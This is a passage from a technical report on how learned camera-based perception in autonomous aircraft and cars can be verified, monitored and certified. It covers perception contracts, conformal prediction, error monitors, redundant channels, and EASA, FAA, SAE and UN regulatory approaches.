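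*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, applies this idea to lane keeping. It starts from the requirement that the vehicle stay in its lane and analyses the steering program to find the largest set of estimates that would meet it. This set serves as the contract for the network, and the paper measures how often the network's estimates fall inside it. It does the same for a farm robot that drives between rows of corn. In high-fidelity simulations, the match exceeded 90% in some conditions but was poor in parts of the state space. The loop is therefore safe when the contract replaces the network, but how closely the network matches the contract is only measured. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises this work for lacking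 a formal bound on how often the contract covers the network's real behaviour.

The group next studied landing an aircraft by camera, in *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. The simulated approach begins 2.3 km out, and the aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the scene and the angle of the sun. Their algorithm fits a contract to sampled images and computes every path the aircraft could take under it. If some of those paths leave the corridor, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and tries again.

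After 12 rounds, it had found a set of lighting conditions under which the aircraft provably stays in the corridor, provided that perception obeys the contract. The set leaves out a pocket of almost normal brightness in which glare from the sun hides the key points, but it includes dimmer scenes with the sun at the same angle, because the sunlight makes up for the dimness. An expert writing an operational design domain by hand would probably have missed this.

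All 30 simulated landings inside the approved conditions stayed in the corridor, while eight of the ten outside them did not. For another group of starting positions, the algorithm found a combination of positions and lighting from which the landing fails, and it failed in all 30 simulations. A second system, which flies a drone through a series of gates, passed all 20 simulations inside its approved conditions and failed 19 of 20 outside them.

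The proof requires every estimate to obey the landing contract, but only 92.4% of 40,000 sampled estimates did. In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% did, which still leaves about 14 violations per landing. The aircraft still landed safely every time, presumably because brief errors have little effect on a slow approach. But the proof doesn't apply to a landing with even one violation, and the 30 successes by themselves show only that fewer than about one landing in ten fails. Li and colleagues add that the contract is meaningful only if the images in use come from the same distribution as the samples.

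Contracts are harder to use on the road, where nobody knows the true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore use the contract to work back from an estimate to a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest one. They simulated a cruise-control and lane-keeping system with three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather. Without the correction, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 bad-weather scenarios and in none of the nine clear ones. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened trips by only 2.8% on average.

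In the remaining 12, the true state was outside the calculated set, so the proof didn't apply. That set comes from a second network, trained on about 5,000 simulated examples, and it contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. The results also depended heavily on the controller. With the same camera network and weather, the correction fixed all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller but only six of 15 with another. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the camera network's accuracy alone.

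### Boeing's taxiing network

TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system, uses a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analysed this loop without the network. They let the estimates be arbitrarily wrong and computed the weakest condition on them that still keeps the aircraft safe. This condition permits harmless mistakes. For instance, if the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right, the network may report that it is centred and pointing right, because the controller turns left in either case. The condition is also compact,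 fitting into a state machine with 301 states when there are 303 possible estimates.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network always meets this condition. They propose using the condition as a monitor that stops the aircraft when a sequence of estimates violates it. In their model, this guarantees safety without a separate sensor, because the aircraft starts from a known position and each command moves it by a known amount, so its position can be calculated from the commands alone. Wind and slipping tyres would move a real aircraft away from that calculated position, so the guarantee would also need a limit on drift. A practical drawback is that the probability of the monitor stopping the aircraft tends to 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

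A different analysis by largely the same team, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), calculates the consequences of the network's mistakes. The team replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates from 11,108 images, and the table stays the same size however large the network is. When the aircraft was pointing right, for example, the network's output was correct in 51.6% of images and "straight" in 37.7%. A standard program then combined the table with models of the controller and aircraft to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps.

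The result depends on the table being right. None of the 629 images taken far to the right of the line produced an estimate on the left, but by the zero-failure bound, about 0.5% of such images still could. The team's confidence calculation left out transitions that never occurred in the data, so it excluded this error. The calculation also couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours. The analysis assumes that the images are representative and that their distribution doesn't change.

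Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* how much that last assumption matters. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line during two stretches of 20 steps each, given at least a 90% probability that it starts on the line and pointing straight.

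| Lighting | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an aircraft in bright light and much too low for one in the dark. Separate tables solve this only if someone has listed every relevant condition, including ones as easy to miss as a wet lens, and collected images for each. Watson and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability of failure for stretches in any order. If each stretch fails with probability at most *ε*, and the aircraft ends each successful stretch in a state that meets the requirements for starting the next, then *k* stretches fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. With *ε* at 3%, the bound is 26% after ten stretches.

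### Conformal prediction

Contracts need a limit on the perception error. Conformal prediction can calculate one from data for any network, without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution.

Engineers collect *n* labelled images that played no part in training and measure the network's error on each, *s*₁ to *sₙ*. They choose a tolerated miss rate *α* and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The limit *q* is the error in position

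$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The error on the next image then satisfies

$$\Pr(s_{n+1}\le q)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

The only assumption is that the *n* + 1 errors are exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands among the lowest *k* with probability at least *k*/(*n* + 1).

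With 999 images and *α* at 1%, *k* is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 4 m, the true distance lies within 4 m of the estimate with at least 99% probability. A guard can therefore subtract 4 m from every estimated distance.

But a 99% guarantee per image is weak for a car. At ten images a second, a camera takes 600 a minute, so the guarantee allows an average of six wrong estimates a minute. The errors can also cluster. The guarantee allows 99 minutes without an error followed by one in which all 600 estimates are wrong, which is roughly what might happen when a car turns into low sun.

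The 99% is also an average over conditions. Suppose a tenth of the images are dark. A network that misses 0.1% of the bright images and 9.1% of the dark ones still achieves 99% overall.

Engineers who want at least a 99% chance of no misses in a whole minute can set *α* to 0.01/600, or one in 60,000. The formula then needs at least 59,999 calibration images, because with fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and the list has no *k*th error. For a miss rate of one in a billion per image, it needs almost a billion images. Like ordinary testing, conformal prediction therefore needs a very large amount of data to guarantee a very low miss rate.

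Another option is to treat a whole drive as one data point and record only its largest error. This requires the drives to be exchangeable, but not the consecutive images within them. With 99 recorded drives, the largest error on any of them is a 99% limit for the next drive. That limit may be so large that the guard brakes constantly, and one drive in 100 can still exceed it.

The system's own actions can also break exchangeability. If engineers calibrate on recordings from a car without a guard and then add a guard that brakes earlier, the car will be in different positions on the road, so its camera will record different images.

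Recent work tries to tighten the limits on perception error and keep them valid over time. Because perception errors vary with the machine's state, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates separate limits for different regions of states. It uses these limits in reachability analysis, which gives a high-confidence guarantee for a whole period rather than one image. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applies conformal prediction while the machine runs. The shield receives a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, rather than a single estimate, and permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set. If the set is large, few actions may be left.

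These methods still need calibration data that resemble the conditions of use. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this by adding a validation step. It builds a model of perception from sample runs, calculates a worst-case probability that the system obeys its rule, and then checks that guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. The check can detect a shift already present in those data, but not one that begins later.

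*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera and its surroundings with a learned model whose random inputs represent everything that varies between images. The verifier bounds the system's behaviour for every starting state and every allowed value of those inputs. In the experiments, random sampling found most of the failing paths before the more compute-intensive analysis began. The proof holds only for the learned model, so someone still has to show that a real camera never produces an estimate outside the model's range.

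### Monitors for unfamiliar or uncertain images

A monitor might detect when perception is likely to be wrong. The system could then slow down, take another picture or hand over to a person.

Păsăreanu and colleagues tested such a monitor on TaxiNet. They extracted rules that use the activity of the network's neurons to predict errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards the image and takes another. Their published counts are enough to calculate how well the monitor detects when the network gets the heading class (left, straight or right) wrong.

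| Heading class | Images | Rejected by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3,333 | 1,143 (34%) |
| Right | 7,775 | 840 (11%) |

Some of the 840 rejections may have been justified, because an estimate can be in the right class and still be more than 5 degrees off. But the monitor missed about two thirds of the wrong headings, and the heading was still wrong for 24% of the images that passed. The monitor improved the calculated safety of the loop, but the network remained far from reliable.

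At ten images a second, an 11% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm every second, so the system can't stop for each of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues let it try again and abort only after several failures in a row. In their model, each new image has the same 17.9% chance of rejection regardless of the previous result, so the chance that ten tries in a row fail and the system aborts would be about 1 in 30 million. But when it is getting dark, consecutive images are similarly dark, so in practice rejections will tend to come in runs, and so will the errors that the monitor misses.

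A simpler monitor uses the network's own confidence. This tends to fail where it is most needed, because training teaches the network to give sensible confidence values only for images like those it has trained on. A typical classifier with two options turns a score *z* into a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the score increases with the brightness of a patch, because bright patches in the training images were usually headlamps. A typical headlamp scores 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. If the score keeps rising in proportion to brightness, glare three times as bright scores 6, which gives a confidence of 99.8%, though no training image contained anything like it.

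Other detectors measure how far an image is from the training data and raise an alarm above some threshold. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, recommends them as guards against unfamiliar inputs. However, engineers have to choose which unfamiliar images to test a detector on, and the share it catches may be different for other kinds. For example, a detector trained in clear weather that catches 95% of foggy scenes may catch far fewer scenes with overturned lorries.

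Changes in an object's classification over time are another possible warning. In the Uber crash, a monitor that slowed the car whenever the classification of an object ahead changed twice within two seconds would have reacted 4.2 seconds before impact. But that rule is easy to invent afterwards, and nobody can tell from one crash how often it would slow a car for a harmless object.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more general version in which the local model predicts what the sensors should report next. A large difference between prediction and measurement, which they call a surprise, triggers slower and more careful reasoning. In their example, which a Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020 suggested to them, a vehicle that the system has been tracking suddenly disappears. One explanation is that a white truck, which the cameras can't distinguish from the clouds behind it, is blocking the view.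 The system adds the suspected truck to its model and changes lanes as a precaution. However, the same truck might cause no surprise on an empty road, where it would hide nothing that the system was tracking. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest assurance from this design and want a conventional emergency backup as well.

### Two channels and the problem of independence

A car can also have two perception systems with different sensors, software and training data. Suppose again that each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. The probability that both miss the same pedestrian is

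$$\Pr(A\text{ and }B\text{ miss})=\Pr(A\text{ misses})\times\Pr(B\text{ misses, given that }A\text{ has missed})$$

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives one in 100 million, but this figure is right only if *B* is no more likely to miss a pedestrian that *A* has missed than any other pedestrian.

Butler and Finelli's objection to separately written programs applies here too. Under the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that *B* misses at most one in 10,000 of the pedestrians that *A* misses requires 30,000 pedestrians whom *A* missed and *B* detected. Since *A* misses only one in 10,000, a developer would need 300 million pedestrians to find that many. Testing the pair directly against a limit of one miss in 100 million would take the same number.

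There is little reason to assume independence without such a test, because some scenes are hard for any perception system. Let *θ* be the probability that a system misses a pedestrian in a particular scene. Suppose *θ* is the same for both systems, and that within any one scene they fail independently. Averaged over all scenes, the probability that both miss is

$$E[\theta^2]=\bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

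The variance is zero only if every scene is equally hard. Suppose instead that *θ* is 10% in one scene out of 1,000 and zero in all the others. Each system then misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall, and one in 100,000 is missed by both. That is 1,000 times the rate obtained by multiplying the two systems' overall miss rates.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that hard cases don't seem to become rarer as developers work through them. They ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown into the car's path, as in the Cruise crash.

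Diversity is still useful. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that combinations of perception systems are more reliable than their members, and they think modest claims of independence can be tested. For example, if system *A* misses one pedestrian in 10,000, showing that system *B* misses at most one in 100 of those takes 300 of *A*'s misses, or about three million pedestrians in all. That result would support a miss rate of one in a million for the pair. Using different kinds of sensor probably helps more than using different training data, since low sun can blind a camera but not a radar.

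The designer must also decide what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it will brake for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it will fail to brake for any obstacle that either one misses. Software that weighs the evidence from both channels can do better than either rule, but the Uber car had software for combining its sensor data and still crashed.

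### Smaller domains with their own guards

Many conventional emergency brakes avoid some of these problems by using radar and simple calculations instead of a trained network, but their coverage is narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby report that tests by the American Automobile Association found current systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. They also cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead can't deal with all of those.

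One proposal uses several conventional guards instead of one, each designed for a micro-ODD, a small part of the operational design domain. In slow traffic, a forward radar could trigger the brakes. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead, so the guard could reduce speed earlier and more gently. A detector would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard. Because each guard handles fewer situations, it should intervene less often and less abruptly.

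If each micro-ODD has its own braking rate, as Koopman and colleagues suggested for RSS, the guarantee depends on the detector identifying the right micro-ODD. For example, if the guard uses 6 m/s² for a dry road, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 s must begin its response 43 m from an obstacle to stop in time. If the detector classifies a wet road as dry and the tyres can manage only 3 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 51 km/h.

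Recognising a motorway or a traffic jam is easier than recognising every pedestrian. A map and a speed measurement may be enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby think a detector could conceivably work without machine learning. They propose the design but give no test results. The design also leaves a gap on ordinary city streets, where no conventional sensor can detect which pedestrians are about to step off the kerb.

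### Changing the task

Sometimes it is better to change the task so that conventional sensors are good enough. Li and colleagues studied a landing system meant for airports without an instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio but is expensive. Installing the radio system would give aircraft a measurement that doesn't depend on a network finding the runway in glare. The choice between learned and conventional perception therefore depends partly on who pays for equipment on the ground.

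The same applies to the shuttle bus that Bloomfield and Rushby would put on its own isolated track. Wheel sensors and markers along the track can measure the shuttle's position, and a conventional signalling system can keep two shuttles apart. A fence keeps pedestrians out, so the guard no longer has to recognise them. "Nobody is on the track" is still an assumption, but staff can inspect the fence, and sensors at the gates can stop the shuttle if someone gets in. But the operator has to pay for the track and maintain it, and the shuttle can only take passengers where the track goes.

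## What regulators will and will not approve

Aviation's software rules are written on the assumption that somebody can read the program, but nobody can inspect a trained network the way an inspector can check a shuttle track's fence by walking along it.

### The mismatch with DO-178C

Developers normally follow DO-178C, an industry guideline from 2011, to show an authority that airborne software is fit to fly. They write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, and write code that implements them. Every piece of code has to trace back to a requirement. The developers also base the tests on the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. Code that the tests never run may mean that a requirement is missing or that the program can do something nobody asked for. The tests must run every statement at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition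 in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

This works well for the quarry drone's turn-back program. The requirement to brake when the fence is closer than the stopping distance becomes a single comparison in the code. A reviewer can point to that comparison, and two tests cover both outcomes, one on each side of the limit.

The program that runs a network is also short, because it repeats the same few lines of arithmetic for every layer. One or two pictures are enough to run every line, so the tests reach full coverage almost at once, and would do so just as quickly with random weights. The network's behavior depends on those weights, perhaps millions of them, but a coverage tool treats them as data.

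*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, describes the same gap as a lack of traceability. People design conventional software so that others can read and audit it. Training produces a neural network's detailed design, and nobody can trace that design directly to the aircraft's requirements.

### Learning assurance

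EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback Initial Regulatory Guidance Machine Learning Algorithms Aircraft Systems* (2021) quotes the agency's early description, which identified the main challenge as guaranteeing that a network trained on samples would also perform adequately on data outside its training set. EASA aimed to open the "AI black box" only "as much as practicable".

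For Pai's sign-reading network, the developer would first write requirements for the images, which might specify how many must show signs at dusk, from what distances, and how many people must check each label. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data represent real use. An auditor can check all of this without understanding the network's weights.

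The developer also writes down the system's operational domain. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of EASA's latest concept paper, the agency calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't link an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred inside the declared conditions, though this is a much weaker link. When conventional software misses a sign, its developers can usually find the faulty line or missing requirement, but when a network does so inside its declared domain, they know they are responsible for the failure and may never find out why it happened.

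Translating the aircraft's domain into the network's isn't straightforward either. "Taxiing in daylight at European airports" has to be expressed as ranges of sign size, brightness and camera angle. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on this step and on keeping the descriptions traceable to each other.

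Developers must next provide evidence of robustness and of generalisation, meaning good performance on new data from the domain. This evidence comes from the tests and proofs described in earlier sections, so it has the same limits. A test on 15,000 signs with no misses supports a miss rate of two in 10,000, whether or not the developer followed an approved process. Following the process makes it easier to believe that the developer chose the signs well and did not train the network on them.

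Once the system is in service, the operator has to watch for falling performance and changes in the data. Some faults are easy to notice, such as a sensor that should report 20 times a second and slows to ten. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, who give this example in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, consider it harder to detect a sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration. It is harder still to detect that the network has missed a sign, because its log shows nothing unusual. The operator finds out only if the pilot notices the sign and reports it, or somebody later reviews the video.

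### A draft standard with a ceiling

SAE and EUROCAE are turning this approach into a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The draft they presented in August 2025 covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and only if the models stay fixed after deployment. This excludes controllers that learn by trial and error and networks that go on learning in flight. Developers also can't use the standard if the usual hazard assessment calls for anything stricter than DAL C, or the comparable grades for air traffic systems. On an airliner, this limit generally excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

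SAE International and EUROCAE present the ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The zero-failure bound provides another possible reason for setting it near that level. On a commuter aeroplane, a major failure may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and demonstrating that rate by testing requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year could complete the test in three years. A hazardous failure may occur at most once in ten million hours, so the same fleet would need 300 years to test for it.

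But the ceiling applies to the assurance level, not to the severity of the failure. On a light single-engine aeroplane, the FAA's typical level is C even for a catastrophic failure, so the ceiling alone wouldn't bar a network from a function that could destroy the aircraft. The test would be harder there than on the commuter aeroplane, since a limit of one catastrophic failure in a million hours requires three million hours of testing without one.

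For larger aircraft, SAE's general guideline for aircraft systems lets a developer assign a lower assurance level to one component if an independent component, developed to the strictest level, protects against the same failure. In principle, a level C network could therefore perform a function whose failure would be catastrophic, provided a level A guard protects against that failure. This is bounded autonomy, and it fails if the guard also needs a network to perceive its surroundings, because the guarantee then depends on a learned component.

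The draft combines two views of error. According to the presentation, a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with an accepted level of error. These views are compatible only if the requirement allows some error. For example, if the requirement permits two missed signs in 10,000, a sign reader that misses one is "correct".

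The standard isn't out yet. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. It lists a separate analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for June 2027, which suggests that the first issue will still exclude that method. The DAL C ceiling is less certain, since the committee warned in 2025 that ballots and consultations could change the draft.

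### EASA's proposals and the FAA's position

EASA didn't wait for the standard before acting on companies' proposals to put neural networks in aircraft. In April 2022 it issued a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that existing rules don't cover adequately. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires an applicant to meet each applicable objective in EASA's first concept paper on machine learning. A concept paper has no legal force by itself, but the special condition made its objectives binding in particular projects before any general rule existed.

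The first general proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, under which aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal is intended to adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave its date as 2026.

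EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. The examples below are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information in the background | sorts engine data for later study |
| 1 | assists a person, who makes the decisions | points out another aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | acts under human oversight | starts an avoidance turn that the pilot can cancel |
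| 3 | operates with little or no human intervention | flies a cargo route with nobody on board |

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper appeared on 3 June 2026 and is the first issue to cover level 3. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August. The document is still only proposed guidance, so it gives companies no right to certify a level 3 aircraft.

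Two of EASA's ideas could make a real difference. According to mefby, EASA would allow "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over human monitoring. Such a system is a guard, and the authority would have to ask how it detects danger. EASA would also give credit for a "net safety benefit". An AI that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one grade lower, though not for the most catastrophic failures. A level B function might then drop to level C and fall under the SAE and EUROCAE standard, if both texts keep their present form. Demonstrating the benefit would be the hard part, since a count of rescues, like the F-16's, isn't enough.

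The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* to "black box" systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or track. It adds that calling a system "AI" doesn't justify a lower standard of control or understanding. EASA would exclude most deep networks if it applied that objection strictly. Instead, the agency wants explanations that suit the user and the situation, and accepts other evidence where a full explanation isn't possible.

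The FAA's main statement is its 2024 *Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance*, which is a plan, not a regulation. It distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before use, from learning AI, which changes during use, and favours a gradual approach that begins with less risky applications. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to use AI and machine-learning functions and certify them with confidence. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA and EASA have agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation.

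### The first candidates for approval

In October 2025, the American pilots' organisation AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. The leading candidate was PilotEye, which uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft and show them to the pilot. The Swiss company Daedalean developed the network, and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne supplied the hardware.

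Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing type of aircraft. Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* says the application covers a list of aircraft models, the goal is level C, and EASA is reviewing the application at the same time. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) says level C is also the goal for a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. Nearly four years after Avidyne applied, the FAA and EASA were still reviewing the application.

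An Avidyne representative told Aerospace Testing International that the aviation industry had already used neural networks to analyse engine data, but not to perform a critical function in real time. An engineer can check a warning about engine wear before anyone acts on it, but a pilot has seconds to react to traffic.

PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane, from two miles away. Two aircraft that far apart, flying head-on at 120 knots each, would meet in 26 seconds. PilotEye detects a small drone from only a few hundred yards. A pilot flying at 120 knots towards a hovering drone 300 yards away has less than five seconds before reaching it. The system is still useful as an extra pair of eyes, because a pilot who gets no alert is no worse off than before unless the system has made them look outside less.

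Avidyne eventually wants to connect PilotEye to an autopilot so that the aircraft can avoid collisions automatically. The network might stay the same, but a false detection could then steer the aircraft into danger instead of putting a misleading symbol on a screen. The developer would have to repeat the hazard assessment, and the resulting level could be higher than C.

### Road vehicles

Road safety authorities rely more on the developer's overall argument. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard from 2020 that Philip Koopman helped write, calls for a safety case, an assurance case about safety. It lists hazards and weaknesses that the argument should address, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or set a number of test miles. The developer also chooses measurements that would show, during operation, if a claim in the case stopped being true. For example, if the case claims that cars recognise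 closed lanes, each time a car enters one counts against the claim, even if nobody gets hurt.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists it beside a draft ISO standard on AI and functional safety, which has an appendix on developers' tools. ISO/PAS 8800 complements older car standards that cover faults and functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken. Like learning assurance, it extends safety work to the data, the training and the period after deployment. But it has no equivalent of the DAL C ceiling, so a developer can apply it to a network that detects pedestrians in the road.

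Under the United Nations system, which Europe and Japan use, an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. It first limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents and management as well as the car's performance in tests. The UN's broader rules for automated driving, which its experts drafted for adoption in 2026, centre on a safety case.

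In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal official has to approve a car before sale. Those standards were developed around equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, so compliance is little evidence of how well software drives. The federal regulator acts mainly after sale, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways without revoking any approval of the car.

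### Process, product and operation

The word "approved" can therefore describe very different decisions.

| What the authority approves | Example | What the approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A process | an audit of how a company manages data, training and safety | whether a particular network works |
| A product | a certificate for a traffic detector on listed aircraft models | whether it suits every place and use |
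| An operation | permission to fly a drone over one quarry | whether it would be safe over a town |

A company can follow a good process and still produce a bad network. An auditor might confirm that the company collected images from 40 airports, checked every label and kept the test images separate, but if all 40 airports use the same style of sign, the network may fail on other styles. Approval of the product requires test results from the finished network, which could reveal this problem, but only if the tests include other styles of sign.

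Regulators can approve an operation despite gaps in the evidence about the product by restricting how the product is used. If nobody knows how a delivery drone behaves in heavy rain, an authority can permit flights only in dry weather. This is easier than improving the drone, and easier to reverse. But the restriction has to stay in place when the company takes the drone to a new city, even if nobody there remembers the reason for it.

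Even all three approvals together wouldn't prove that a system is safe. Fisher and colleagues point out that authorities usually assume the set of hazards is finite, can be identified by developers beforehand, and doesn't change during the system's life. Every part of that assumption can fail for a car on public roads.

### When the network changes

The simplest way to keep an approval valid is to freeze the network, as the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard requires. The tests then always apply to the version in use, but known mistakes stay in service until the developer has a new version approved. The environment can also change while the network stays the same. An airport may replace its signs, or small drones may become common in airspace where they were rare when the developer collected the data.

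Retraining can correct these problems but may cause new mistakes. Suppose the sign reader misses 20 of 100,000 test signs, and a retrained version misses 15. The new version reads 12 of the signs that the old one missed, but misses seven that the old one read. If the two versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that read any of these 19 signs, and the new version would read 12 or more of them about 18% of the time. So the improvement could easily be luck. Somebody also has to decide whether the seven new misses are acceptable, especially if they are all from the same airport.

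The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers of medical devices get approval for planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application. For instance, a plan might allow a company to retrain image-reading software for a new model of scanner, provided the retrained software passes a stated test. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to diagnose another disease, may need a new review.

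For the sign reader, a plan could permit retraining on data from new airports and forbid any change to the cameras or the declared domain. It could set a maximum miss rate for each lighting condition and require the developer to return to the authority if the new version fails at any airport where the old one worked. Updating the system under such a plan would be much faster than getting a new certificate, and outsiders could see the rules before the test results.

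The test itself can wear out, however. Suppose it wrongly passes a version that is no better than the old one 5% of the time. If the developer trains 20 such versions and tests each of them, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

when the results are independent. The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or provide fresh test images, preferably ones that the developer hasn't seen. It also can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, and those are often the ones that follow an accident.

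UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software, requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing updates and to check whether each update affects the vehicle's existing approvals. This keeps track of what changed and who approved it, but doesn't solve the technical problem of working out what retraining did to the network. On aircraft, a guard that follows ASTM's F3269 standard reduces that problem, but only for the properties the guard enforces.

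### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr et al., 2022) proposes replacing the single yes-or-no decision with a list that authorities revise as they learn. Each entry pairs a use with a context, such as "deliver parcels" with "suburb". The developer describes the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, what counts as success there, and the variations it must withstand. Any of these can change after a test.

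Testing has three stages, and a system can return to an earlier one. The first takes place in a laboratory or simulation, where changes are easy to make. Engineers then test the system in difficult real situations, under close control, to find where it fails. Finally, people use it in the permitted contexts while the developer monitors its reliability and checks whether the system's criteria for success match the users'.

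Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that has to land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection. It must not land on a delivery robot that moves about on the ground below. Let *p*₁ be the probability at each step that the drone loses its connection, and *p*₂ the probability that it regains the connection while it waits. At first the engineers know neither number and assume that they are equal. Under that assumption, the drone in the model completes its delivery without incident at least about 93% of the time.

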